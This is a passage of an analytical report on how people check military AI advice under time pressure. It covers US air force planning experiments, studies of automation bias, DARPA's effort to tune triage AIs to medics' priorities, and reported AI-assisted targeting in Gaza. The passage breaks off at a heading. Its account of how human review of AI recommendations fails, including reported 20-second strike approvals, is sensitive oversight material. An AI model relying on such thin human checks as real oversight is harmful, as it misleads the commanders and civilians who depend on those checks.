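Checking the plans takes up almost all of this time. Software ten times as fast would save about seven seconds, whereas raising the share of viable plans from 50 to 97 per cent would save nearly four minutes. Having more viable plans would also make the accepted ones much safer, because an officer who misses some flaws will miss fewer if the plans contain fewer.

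Checking plans also reduces the AI's speed advantage over people. In DASH-2, the AI finished its batch 120 times as fast as the staff finished theirs. If 70 per cent of the plans in each batch were viable and both batches needed the same checks, the staff would have a verified plan after about 21.7 minutes and the AI's user after about 5.8, which is less than four times as fast.

If the time limit is five minutes, the officer can complete only one check. When half the plans are viable, the officer will reject the first plan half the time and then have to act on an unchecked one or do nothing. Four officers could check four plans at once, which would give them a 94 per cent chance of finding at least one viable plan if the flaws were independent. But this would take a total of 16 minutes of skilled work, which the experiment was meant to save, and the extra checks would help much less if the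 plans shared a flaw.

Programmers could also automate some of the checks. For example, software could reject infrared weapons under heavy cloud in a fraction of a second, once someone had thought of the rule and supplied the weather data. The officer would still have to look for the flaws that nobody had anticipated, which are likely to take longer than average to find. An officer who starts from the machine's plan may also stay too close to it, a concern that came out of wargames at the US Army War College.

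### Who chooses the options

Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, then commander of the squadron that hosted DASH, says in SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’* that a person will always make the final decision. Ohlund, however, describes a move from humans in the loop to humans on the loop, in which the computer will make all the recommendations, sort them and put them in order, and a person "will then just make some final decisions". This appears to keep human approval, so it is closer to what is usually called a human in the loop.

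The person's influence can still shrink a great deal. A tool that finds 300 options for a problem has to rank them, since no commander will read them all. A commander who looks at only the top three relies on the software to have ranked the other 297 lower for good reasons. If it ranks plans by speed, the commander may never see a slower plan that puts fewer aircraft at risk. This is autonomy in the sense used by Bakken and his colleagues (2023), even though the software cannot give orders.

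### From one step to several

None of the DASH-3 tools was ready for operational use, unlike Maven, the targeting software that US forces already use. Ohlund expects such tools to become components of a larger command system. Generating courses of action is only one of the 13 steps in battle management, and errors can build up across them. If each step is right 97 per cent of the time, and errors are independent and go uncorrected, three steps will all be right 91 per cent of the time, and all 13 only 67 per cent.

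In May 2026, the air force tested the first part of such a chain in an experiment called MASH, the "multi-decision" version of DASH. Software from the Air Force Research Laboratory connected different companies' tools, so that one identified possible actions, another matched weapons to them and a third built the courses of action. *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) quotes Captain Adam Sochia, whose team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task a week earlier and could now do five or six. Sochia called the tool's options accurate, but the article gives no viability rate. The team had also practised for a week, so the improvement may not all be due to the software.

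The operators in MASH also looked for weaknesses in the tools' reasoning and reported them to programmers sitting behind them. Elizabeth Frost, who led the laboratory's part in the experiment, saw a remarkable increase in the number and quality of plans in the second week. Such direct feedback is a good way to improve software quickly, but it makes the results harder to generalise, because the programmers were adjusting the tools to the same people and the same kind of scenario used to judge them. A stricter test would freeze the software and give it to a new crew with new problems. In *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026), Ohlund told DefenseScoop that analysis of the data was still under way and that "initial trends" resembled the earlier results. Four allied nations sent observers to the experiment.

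The air force announced the end of another DASH experiment on 8 September 2026 (Edwards, 2026, *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*). A Space Force officer led the crew, and the rules of engagement changed during the scenario. Software measured how the crew worked with and without the companies' tools and showed the results immediately (Henley, *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*). Frost concluded that a well-designed combination of people and machines can free up operators' attention, but the air force released no figures for speed or quality.

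Ohlund plans to give future crews ambiguous problems that involve trade-offs and have no perfect answer. These would be closer to real command decisions, but a viability score would be less useful for judging the crews' plans. For example, one plan might destroy a radar today at a high risk of losing two aircraft, while another might destroy it tomorrow at no risk to aircraft. Reviewers could find both plans viable and still disagree about which the software should have recommended. To score that choice, the organisers would have to ask the commander beforehand how much risk to aircraft was acceptable to avoid a day's delay.

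## Experiments on people who check AI advice under time pressure

In the air force's planning experiments, the officer who had to approve each plan was the safeguard against bad ones. The calculation of checking times was based on the assumption that this officer would miss the problem in one out of five flawed plans, but nobody has published a measured rate. Researchers have measured similar failures in other settings, mostly among students and cadets. People who check a machine's advice may accept it when it is wrong, which is called automation bias, or reject it when it is better than their own judgement, which is called algorithm aversion.

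### A ranking that saved time

The US Navy designed the Tactical Tomahawk cruise missile so that an operator could redirect it in flight. When a new target appeared, the operator would have to choose which missile to send. Cummings and Guerlain tested two paper versions of a display for this task on 64 engineering students in *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*. Both versions listed the three missiles that could reach the target and the time left to redirect each one. One version also ranked the missiles, using darker circles for better matches. Each student solved one problem with the ranking and one without, while another student timed them with a stopwatch.

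Half the students had a piece of intelligence that changed the right answer, but the algorithm could not take it into account, so its ranking was wrong for them.

The students decided significantly faster with the ranking, but their answers were no more accurate overall. Those with a wrong ranking made significantly more mistakes than those with a correct one and decided just as quickly, so there is no sign that the conflict with the intelligence made them think for longer. The extra intelligence may have made their problem harder even without the wrong ranking, which would account for some of the mistakes. The designers took a cautious view and let the software find the candidate missiles but not recommend one, leaving the choice to the operator.

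A 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, in fields such as aviation and process control, found a similar pattern. Routine performance tended to be better with more automation, with a rank correlation of 0.51 (a value of 1 would mean that every increase in automation brought an improvement). But when the automation failed and people had to do the task themselves, those who had relied on more of it tended to do worse, with a correlation of −0.34. The harm was most likely when the software selected the action as well as analysing information. The Tomahawk's designers stopped automating close to that point.

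A student who chooses a missile unaided has to compare the candidates with everything in the briefing, and so comes across the intelligence. Students who see a ranking can answer without making that comparison, but they then lack the knowledge that would expose the mistake. Skipping the comparison saves time and seldom does harm when the software is usually right. Cummings and Guerlain also describe an experiment on aircraft icing, in which pilots with accurate advice did better than unaided pilots, and pilots with wrong advice did worse.

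Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such experiments can predict performance in complex workplaces, which they regard as essentially unpredictable. The meta-analysis also measured what happened after a complete breakdown, which an operator can hardly miss. A commander may not notice the failure when a system that seems to be working gives a plausible but wrong recommendation.

### West Point cadets and the public

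Experience with AI affects how much people rely on it, but more experience does not always reduce reliance. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as belonging to their own military or an adversary's, with advice from an AI or a human analyst. People with the least background in AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little more background tended to rely on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those with the most. Only 25 of the 9,000 answered both test questions about AI correctly, so the survey provides little evidence about real experts.

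Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. Participants had seven or ten seconds to compare an aircraft's wings and tail with a guide. They gave an answer, saw the advice and could then change their answer. The advice was wrong at random, about half the time.

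In the five easier rounds, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, compared with 9.0 per cent for the public. These percentages include the trials in which the AI was right. For trials with wrong advice, the rates estimated from the study's regression are 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public, which are better estimates of how often a checker fails when the AI is wrong.

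The study also reports that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 per cent of trials and the public in 45.1 per cent, which would make aversion far more common than automation bias. These figures are probably much too high. Kahn and colleagues say they counted only advice that contradicted the participant's first answer. But the 236 cadets had five easy rounds each, with AI advice in 44 per cent of the rounds. That makes about 519 trials with advice, and the analysis includes 516, so it seems to count cadets who had the right answer, saw that the AI agreed and kept it. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot fully separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

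The same counts allow a rough estimate of whether the advice helped. If half of it was correct, the AI led the cadets to change about 30 wrong answers to right ones and 20 right answers to wrong ones, while the public changed about 80 to right and 143 to wrong. With only two possible answers, advice that was wrong half the time was no better than a guess, so the best policy was to ignore it, which the cadets came closer to doing.

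Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets' education in AI and military decision making may explain the difference. The cadets were also better at the task, with 77 per cent of their practice answers correct against 52 per cent for the public, which is barely better than guessing. The gap in automation bias remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, age, sex and background in AI. But background in AI did not predict who would follow wrong advice, which weakens the case that AI education made the difference. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

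Cadets changed their answers 8.5 per cent of the time when the experimenters described the adviser as extensively tested, and 4.6 per cent of the time when they described it as still in testing. Kahn and colleagues treat this difference as a sign of well-calibrated trust. The cadets responded reasonably to the description, but the "tested" adviser was wrong just as often as the other. Trust based on a description is well calibrated only if the description is accurate, as the Patriot crews' misplaced trust in their system showed.

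### Soldiers who discounted the machine

In *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross studied decisions to approve air strikes. They built a replica of a real AI targeting system and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reproduced by Schneier (2026) in *AI for Military Support*. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. More detailed information removed the difference.

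The researchers found no evidence of automation bias, though Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, warns that this is a single study with clear limitations. It measured officers' willingness to approve a strike, not whether they were right about the target. Whether reluctance to follow the software is a mistake depends on whether the software is more accurate than the officers. Shereshevsky also mentions no time limit, so the result may not apply to an officer who has 20 seconds for each target, as some reportedly did in Gaza.

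In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed each of 81 Australian officer cadets 12 video clips of about 20 seconds. The cadets controlled a remote gun and had to decide whether to shoot a person who approached their colleagues. Some clips had labels for what the person was carrying, in the style of object-recognition software. The cadets mostly ignored the labels, and there was no statistically significant difference in how often they followed the rules of engagement with correct labels, wrong labels or no labels.

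The cadets knew that the labels might be wrong, and they could see the rifle or camera. The margins of error were also wide enough to hide a modest effect. Still, the result fits the low rate of automation bias at West Point, where participants could check the advice against the picture. Neither experiment shows how often a commander would accept a wrong label if they received only the word "hostile" and had no picture to check.

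### Advice within two and a half seconds

In *The Timing Dependencies of Trust*, Baker, Hinton and colleagues (2026) had 17 paid volunteers watch a simulated night flight from a drone's viewpoint through a virtual-reality headset. An aiming mark appeared over each object, and the volunteers had 2.5 seconds to decide whether it was a target. The mark turned red or blue to show the AI's advice. One AI gave its advice immediately and was right 78 per cent of the time, while the other took roughly 0.9 to 1.6 seconds and was right 90 per cent of the time.

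The last row of the table combines the published figures, weighting each by how often the AI was right or wrong.

| | Fast AI | Slow AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI's accuracy | 78% | 90% |
| People's accuracy when the AI was right | 87.1% | 90.3% |
| People's accuracy when the AI was wrong | 50.2% | 61.1% |
| People's overall accuracy | 79.0% | 87.4% |

With the fast AI, the human check raised accuracy by about one percentage point over the AI alone. With the slow AI, it lowered accuracy by nearly three points, because people spoiled more right answers than they rescued wrong ones. The general formula is:

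Overall accuracy = r × k + (1 − r) × c

Here r is the AI's accuracy, k is the share of decisions people get right when the AI is right, and c is the share they get right when it is wrong. A human check improves on the AI only if (1 − r) × c is greater than r × (1 − k). This becomes harder as the AI improves, since there are fewer errors to correct and more right answers to wrongly overrule. If an AI is right 99 per cent of the time and a person wrongly overrules 2 per cent of its correct answers, the check lowers accuracy even if the person corrects every error. A force might still want the check if it prevents attacks on airliners but makes a few interceptions late.

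Baker and colleagues conclude that instant advice produced "blind compliance", while the delay gave people time to form their own impression, which conflicted with the AI's advice. This is plausible, but the slow AI was also more accurate, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of timing from that of reliability. The experiment also had no condition without AI, so it doesn't show how well people would have done alone. Answers after 2.5 seconds counted as misses, so some of the failures with the slow AI may have been due to hesitation.

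The researchers also simulated teams by combining the answers of eight people at a time. These teams were right every time when the slow AI was wrong, but only 74 per cent of the time when the fast AI was wrong, because it had misled many members about the same objects. Adding reviewers is therefore a weaker safeguard than it seems if they all see the machine's answer first.

### Learning which adviser to trust

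In the aircraft and drone tasks, each decision stood alone, but a commander usually makes a series of decisions, sees the result later and has to work out which piece of advice caused it. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026) studied this with a naval battle game and 26 civilian video-game players. Each player commanded five aircraft for up to seven minutes and had 30 seconds for each decision. One AI advised how many aircraft to use for defence, and another advised how many to send to attack. Neither AI had a fixed error rate, but both gave advice that fell short of the best strategies.

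The timing of the defence mattered most. Players scored better if they launched defenders late and gradually, but the defence AI tended to recommend launching several at once as soon as the enemy arrived. After a bad game, many players kept their defensive strategy and instead delayed their attacks, which made little difference. Parakh and Feigh interpret this as blaming the wrong adviser. They also offer a simpler explanation, that players held attack aircraft in reserve because they thought they had lost due to weak defence.

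People also revise their trust in AI slowly. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reports a non-military experiment in which 240 people used one AI for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images. The AI's accuracy differed between tasks, but people carried some of their trust from one task to the next. Trust that was 10 percentage points higher at the end of one task predicted trust 3 to 4 points higher at the start of the next. Within each task, people adjusted their trust in the right direction, but only about half as much as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities, requires.

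For example, suppose an officer sees a tool get 18 of 20 cases right, then only 5 of the next 10 after a software update. If the officer weights all 30 cases equally, the estimate of the tool's accuracy should fall from 90 to about 77 per cent. An officer who adjusted only half as much would estimate about 83 per cent. Even 77 per cent may be too high, because the first 20 cases involved the old software.

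### Two games at the Army War College

In July 2025, the US Army War College observed how AI advice affected longer planning tasks. Wilcox and Metcalf report that on 18 July, a team in a Pacific wargame used Donovan, a tool from Scale AI. The organisers had at first discouraged its use because of problems in earlier games. As soon as they allowed it, the team asked for a plan, which looked sound but required resources the team did not have.

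The players took 30 minutes to realise this. Even then, one of them replied, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf say the delay nearly cost the team the game. They call the effect anchoring, in which a first suggestion influences later thinking too much. But people also become attached to plans they have written themselves, and Wilcox and Metcalf do not report how long other teams took to find flaws in their own. The planning tools in the air force experiments produced a plan in seconds, but half an hour spent on a flawed plan would be many times longer than the time saved.

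In the 1 July exercise, army strategists were drafting a response to a Chinese cyberattack, and the AI did not raise Taiwan. This illustrates an error of omission, in which people fail to act because the AI does not prompt them. The West Point study could measure only errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice. But the AI may not have caused the omission, because the lead facilitator had noticed students leaving Taiwan out since it became less prominent in the news. The students also ended up with a much less aggressive policy than the AI had first recommended, so it did not anchor them on how aggressive to be.

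Both accounts are anecdotes, and a newer model than GPT-4o might have factored in the shortage of resources or mentioned Taiwan. People would then have fewer errors to catch, but they would not necessarily be better at catching them.

### Remedies and their cost in time

A remedy for automation bias can do more harm than the bias if it stops people from using good advice. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a study in which AI raised the accuracy of 40 clinicians reading knee scans from 87.2 to 96.4 per cent. The researchers attributed almost half of the remaining mistakes to automation bias. Eliminating the bias would therefore have raised accuracy by less than two percentage points, compared with a loss of about nine from removing the AI.

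#### Training on failures

Training takes time before an engagement but not during it. Parakh and Feigh cite research in which people who first saw an AI make a correct suggestion later relied on it more than people who first saw it make a wrong one. Wilcox and Metcalf recommend that planners deliberately make models fail in training before using them in operations. But Biswas and colleagues cite evidence that a few visible errors can reduce trust more than they should, and that this distrust can spread to unrelated systems.

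It is hard to show trainees enough failures without exaggerating how common they are. If software is wrong once in 50 cases and each case takes 20 seconds, a trainee needs more than five and a half hours to see 20 failures at their natural rate. A course could show 20 failures in a few minutes, but it would then have to teach how rare they are and which conditions cause them. The force would also have to repeat some of the training after each major software update. Training also has limits, since CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* finds that badly designed interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained users such as pilots.

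#### Displaying confidence

A confidence score takes about a second to read, and it can save time by showing the officer which cases to check. Suppose software classifies 100 objects, 80 with 99 per cent confidence and 20 with 70 per cent. If those figures are accurate, it will make 6.8 errors on average, six of them among the 20 doubtful cases. An officer who needs ten seconds per check could examine those 20 in 200 seconds, instead of spending 1,000 seconds on all 100.

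The method fails if the score does not measure the chance of being right. Half of Parakh and Feigh's players saw a score that showed how far the software rated its chosen action above the alternatives, but software can give a bad action a much higher rating than the rest. The analysis combined these players with those who saw no score, so it does not show whether the score helped. A decoy like Devitt's cardboard truck would also get a high score, so the officer's attention would be directed elsewhere.

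#### Judging before seeing the advice

Wilcox and Metcalf want planners to think about a problem before they consult the AI. The West Point participants had to do this, which may be one reason they seldom followed wrong advice. None of these experiments compared thinking first with consulting the AI first while holding everything else constant, but the recommendation makes sense because people who have already examined the evidence are more likely to notice when the AI's advice conflicts with it.

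Making a judgement before seeing the AI's recommendation adds as much time as that judgement takes. In the air-defence example, software left the commander 85 seconds to decide about the slower object, which is enough time for a 20-second judgement first. For the faster object, the whole time available was 27 seconds, and the same judgement would use most of it. In planning, people who wrote a full plan first would lose nearly all the time that the AI saves, since the staff in the second air force experiment needed about 16 minutes for theirs. A quicker alternative is to spend two minutes listing the resources and limits that any plan must respect. Such a list might have exposed the flaw in the wargame plan immediately.

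#### Showing the evidence

In the Israeli study, more detailed information closed the gap between human and AI sources. Hiring research described by BrainFacts found that showing several ratings instead of one overall score also reduced over-reliance, but reminding people that they were responsible for the decision did not. A force that relies on formal responsibility to make commanders check AI advice carefully should therefore find out whether it does.

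Kahn and colleagues warn that explanations which are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. Evidence also takes time to read. If a display shows three pieces of evidence and each takes five seconds to absorb, the commander facing the faster object has 12 seconds left to think, compared with the 20 seconds used by the commander in the original example. If the display showed only the piece most likely to reveal a mistake, reading it would take five seconds, but the designers would have to know beforehand which mistake to expect.

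## DARPA's programme on delegating battlefield triage to AI

In the Moment (ITM), a programme that DARPA launched in 2022, investigates how people could come to trust an AI with urgent decisions when competent people disagree about which outcome is best. Nobody knows whether such a decision was right, even afterwards, whereas in most of the experiments on AI advice the researchers knew whether the advice was right. ITM's main test case is triage, in which medics decide which casualties to treat first.

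The problem is worst when there are more casualties than the available staff and supplies can handle. *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments* (Smith, Bedoya and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the 2017 Las Vegas shooting, after which a small team at one hospital had to triage more than 200 people with gunshot wounds over several hours.

DARPA's call for proposals, *In the Moment (ITM)* (2022), explains why the usual way of testing AI fails for battlefield triage. Testers can measure how accurately software recognises objects in photographs because people agree on what the photographs show. Triage experts often disagree about whether a decision was an error, and without that agreement there is no error rate to put into the expected-loss formula.

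*DARPA’s In the Moment (ITM) Program* (Turek, 2024) defines trust as willingness to delegate. F-16 pilots came to trust their software by seeing it save people, but that works only where everyone recognises a success. ITM's alternative is to base trust on how closely the AI resembles the person delegating, since a medic might delegate to an AI that weighs risks and patients as the medic would. Turek says the programme focuses on human characteristics, such as tolerance of risk, rather than on error rates.

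DARPA suggests, for example, that a soldier with little medical training could use an AI modelled on a group of experienced medics, or that the head of a field hospital could have one tuned to their own priorities. The AI would be "off the loop", with nobody approving or supervising its decisions. It would still have little autonomy as Bakken and his colleagues used the term in 2023, because a person's priorities would determine which outcome it pursued. In DARPA's *Developing Trustworthy AI to Inform Decisions When Every Moment Counts* (2023), Turek, then the programme's manager, also expected versions that people could override.

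### From a medic's answers to an alignment score

Researchers first need to know which attributes make experts choose differently. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) took its list of attributes from earlier research and interviews with triage experts. Later evaluations used four attributes: how much medics consider a patient's blame for the situation (merit focus), favour their own unit (affiliation focus), protect themselves, and search for more casualties instead of staying with the ones they have.

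Researchers measure an attribute in a person by posing a series of dilemmas, each with a few possible answers that they have scored for that attribute. The person's answers give a profile, and engineers then tune an AI to match it. *Large Language Model Regression for Fine-grained and Aligned Decision-Making in Medical Triage* (Adams, Veenhuis and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to rate from 0 to 100 how strongly each option expresses the attribute. Simple arithmetic, not the model, then picks the option closest to the target profile.

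One of their dilemmas takes place in a medical tent after an attack. A soldier from the medic's own unit has substantial internal injuries, and an enemy fighter has a severe puncture wound to the thigh. The rules of engagement require the medic to treat Americans and others neutrally. A competent medic might start with the soldier, fearing that the internal injuries will kill sooner, or with the enemy, because a tourniquet can quickly control bleeding from a leg and internal injuries need a surgeon. Adams and colleagues give treating the soldier a score of 100 for "ingroup bias", their name for favouring one's own unit, and treating the enemy a score of 10.

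Suppose two medics each face four dilemmas with these same scores. The AI in the table is tuned to Medic 1.

| | Medic 1 | Medic 2 | AI tuned to Medic 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dilemma 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Dilemma 2 | 100 | 10 | 100 |
| Dilemma 3 | 100 | 10 | 100 |
| Dilemma 4 | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Average | 77.5 | 32.5 | 100 |
| AI's alignment with this medic | 0.775 | 0.325 | |

To calculate the alignment score, researchers divide the averages by 100 and subtract the gap between them from 1:

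Alignment score = 1 − |AI's average − person's average|

For Medic 1, this gives 1 − |1.00 − 0.775| = 0.775. In this example, the tuned AI favours the soldier every time because 100 is closer than 10 to the target of 77.5, whereas Medic 1 favoured the soldier only three times in four. Dilemmas with a wider range of scores would reduce this discrepancy.

An average also doesn't show which patients the AI chose. An AI that treated the soldier only in dilemma 4 would average 32.5 and get a perfect score of 1 with Medic 2, even though the two disagreed in half the cases. Cohn, Bixler and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness*, found that when the target was a single number, scores clustered between about 0.3 and 0.5, even for AI decisions designed to match perfectly. They switched to comparing the distribution of a person's answers with the distribution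 of the AI's. This distinguishes a medic who always takes a middle course from one who alternates between extremes, but a medic and an AI can still have the same distribution while choosing different patients.

Tuning brings the software closer to its targets. Adams and colleagues report that their AI's alignment scores were on average 31 per cent higher than those of a baseline, in which the same kind of language model chose directly without a target.

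### Whether medics prefer an AI that resembles them

The decisive test is whether people would delegate to the AI. In DARPA's proposed experiment, triage professionals would compare the decisions of a tuned AI, a baseline AI and an experienced person without knowing which is which. The goal was for the professionals to prefer the tuned AI to the baseline 60 per cent of the time in the programme's first phase and 85 per cent in the second.

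Cohn and colleagues tested two attributes in an early trial with 32 military medics, emergency physicians, nurses and paramedics: the priority a person gives to saving the most lives, and the priority they give to patients' quality of life afterwards. Alignment on either attribute did not significantly predict trust. Participants answered only about 12 questions per attribute, although Cohn and colleagues estimated that an accurate profile needs 30 to 50.

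For the next study, the researchers shortened the scenarios, added an objective estimate of how badly each patient was hurt, and showed participants the options the AI had rejected. Alignment predicted trust and delegation for saving lives, but not for quality of life. When the researchers rescored the same data with a new method, alignment predicted them for quality of life as well. Because they devised this method after a weak result, it may fit chance patterns in the data, so the quality-of-life finding needs confirmation with new participants.

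*Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, by McVay, de Visser and colleagues, reports the strongest results, from a study of 64 military medical personnel, mostly combat medics. Each participant answered dilemmas and then saw decisions by three AIs: one tuned to a profile close to their own, one tuned to a very different profile, and a baseline. Participants tended to trust an AI more when it was more closely aligned with them, and they chose the aligned AI over the baseline in 85 per cent of forced choices, which matches DARPA's second target.

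However, the correlation between alignment and trust was only about 0.22, so alignment accounted for roughly 5 per cent of the variation in trust ratings. The two findings are compatible, because a forced choice reveals even a slight preference that would be hidden in ratings by differences in how people use the scale. But a medic who would trust neither AI with a patient still has to pick one, so a forced choice also hides reluctance. McVay and colleagues report no comparison with a human medic, though DARPA's original design included one. The 85 per cent figure also compares a tuned AI with an untuned one. A forced choice between the two tuned AIs would test resemblance better, since they differ only in whose priorities they follow.

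Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) ran trials using DARPA's methods at Colchester and Brize Norton in October 2025. According to Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, participants judged a "medic" whose priorities matched or conflicted with theirs, and learned only afterwards that it was an AI. Dstl was still analysing the results when it described the trials in March 2026.

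ITM's second phase began in April 2025, according to Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*. DARPA originally planned for it to last 18 months, until around October 2026, but no final evaluation appears to be public. Kitware, which employs Adams and colleagues, is now extending the method to cybersecurity, where a defender may have to choose between keeping a system running and keeping its data secret.

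### Shared priorities and shared mistakes

ITM is based on the assumption that people have good reason to trust a decider who resembles them. The experiment by Smith and colleagues casts doubt on this. They showed triage decisions to 263 civilians with no medical training. The odds of a higher trust rating were 1.87 times as great when the AI had made the same choice as the participant, even though agreement with an untrained person is poor evidence that an AI is good at triage.

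Smith and colleagues' estimates don't support their suggestion that explanations helped most when people already agreed with the AI. Without an explanation, people who disagreed with the AI lost, if anything, more trust in it than people who agreed, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. So there is little sign that people who agreed with the AI were using its explanations to check whether they were right to agree.

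An AI that copies a medic's mistakes would also be hard for that medic to supervise. If each of them misjudges the injuries in 10 cases out of 100 and their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong in about one case, and the medic has a chance of catching the AI's other nine errors. If the AI has learned the medic's mistakes, both will be wrong in the same ten cases, and the medic won't notice any of the errors.

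DARPA replies that the programme aims to copy people's priorities, not their skill. It would base its models on people already trusted with such decisions, and the AI would draw its medical knowledge from approved documents. McVay and colleagues describe the goal as "AI beyond competence", which implies that competence has already been established.

The distinction is sound, but a medic's choices may not reveal it. The medic who treated the soldier first for fear of internal bleeding scores 100 for ingroup bias, the same as one who simply preferred a comrade. An AI tuned to either would learn to favour comrades. The severity estimates that Cohn and colleagues added should help, because medics who start from the same estimate are less likely to choose differently because one misjudged an injury. A medic's hurried answers may also differ from their considered ones. A survey in *Position* (2026)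 describes an AI that reasons as people would want to "if you had sufficient time and information", and, as a separate option, one that corrects a person's systematic errors. Either is probably a better target than what a medic does under pressure.

A force should not copy some priorities into an AI, even when it has measured them accurately. In the tent scenario, the baseline AI treated the enemy, citing the rules of engagement. The AI tuned to a high ingroup bias treated the soldier because of group affiliation, which the rules exclude as a consideration. In another example from Adams and colleagues, an AI told to give weight to moral judgement treats a bombing victim with a moderately bleeding arm before the bomber, who is bleeding massively from the abdomen. The First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to determine the order of treatment. A medic might gladly delegate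 to an AI that puts the soldier or the victim first, but a commander would have to forbid both choices. The attributes therefore need limits that no individual's profile can override.

### What patients gain or lose

A commander can judge from medics' willingness to delegate whether they would use the AI, which can save patients only if it is used. Their willingness does not show whether more patients would live. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* argues that a person deciding whether to delegate should weigh an agent's values against its accuracy and the range of actions open to it. For example, one AI might share a medic's priorities in 95 cases out of 100 but misread the injuries in 20, while another shares them in 85 and misreads the injuries in 5. If the medic would endorse a decision only when the AI shares the medic's priorities and reads the injuries correctly,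 and the failures are independent, the first AI makes about 76 such decisions and the second about 81, so the second serves the medic's aims better even though it shares the medic's priorities less often.

ITM's main tests could not show that difference. DARPA gave the software the facts of each scenario directly, so that sensing problems would not hold up research on decisions, and left imperfect information to separate experiments. In the field, someone or something has to find the wounds, and a medic who has examined every patient has already used much of the time that delegation was supposed to save. The evaluations report neither the time saved nor the effect on patients.

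Lee's student thesis at Arizona State University examined performance in a simplified triage task. Participants never delegated to collaborators whose goals conflicted with theirs. Better triage was more often associated with human collaborators who shared the participant's goals, so any benefit of shared goals between people may not extend to machines.

People can agree that a triage decision is bad even when they disagree about the best one. Two medics may differ over whether to save the soldier or the enemy, but both will reject a plan under which both patients die when either could have lived. Outcomes can therefore expose some bad decisions, though defenders of the programme could argue that they cannot settle the matter where there is no right answer. *Systematic Characterization of the Effectiveness of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2024) similarly argues that the values involved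 in triage rule out a single gold standard.

Researchers could test for such failures even if they agreed on nothing else. Kitware already uses software that simulates patients' injuries and vital signs. Tuned AIs, baselines and medics could treat the same simulated casualties under time pressure, and the researchers could record deaths, disabilities and how long each patient waited for care. If a tuned AI lost more patients of every kind than the medic it resembled, no set of priorities would justify delegating to it, however many medics preferred it. If it saved more lives but left more survivors disabled, the medics could debate that result directly.

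## AI-assisted targeting in Gaza and Iran

In the air campaigns over Gaza from 2023 and Iran in 2026, the attackers often set their own deadlines, whereas in triage the deadline depends on the patients' injuries. Israeli and American officers kept formal authority over the strikes, while AI helped them find targets much faster than analysts had before. Some targets, such as a truck about to launch a rocket, would have been gone within minutes, but many others were buildings that would still have been there a week later. A force that is short of time because it wants to hit more targets each day can slow down or employ more reviewers, but it may have no remedy when the enemy moves quickly.

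### Gospel and Lavender

The Israeli military's Gospel system recommends buildings and other structures to attack, and its Lavender system marks people as potential targets. Much of what the public knows about both systems comes from reports that *+972 Magazine* and its Hebrew partner *Local Call* published in November 2023 and April 2024, based on interviews with anonymous Israeli intelligence officers.

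Gospel combines intelligence from many sources and proposes targets, which analysts then review. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said in 2023 that analysts used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza, whereas the machine produced 100 a day in the war of May 2021. Israel attacked about half of them. The military has said it aims for a complete match between the machine's recommendation and the analyst's own identification. A high match rate is reassuring if the analysts work from separate evidence, but the rate would also rise if tired analysts stopped disagreeing with the machine.

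According to six officers, Lavender gives almost every resident of Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Engineers trained it on data about known members, and it looks for people with similar features, such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant or changing phones often. Commanders could get more targets by lowering the score at which a person counted as a militant. That cutoff sets the balance between false engagements and missed threats, as the firing threshold does in an air-defence battery.

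The officers said that Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in the first weeks of the war. Staff checked a random sample of several hundred by hand and found that about 90 per cent were linked to the armed groups. The army then let officers treat the list as if people had compiled it. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each name before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. Another program sent an alert when a marked man entered his home, and the air force often bombed him there, with his family.

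The Israeli military denies much of this. It says that it does not use AI to identify militants or predict who is one, that the system is only a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. Neither the directives nor the testimony of six anonymous officers can establish how long analysts usually spent on each target or how common the 20-second approvals were. Records of when officers opened and approved each file could settle this, but the military has not published any.

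### What 20 seconds can catch

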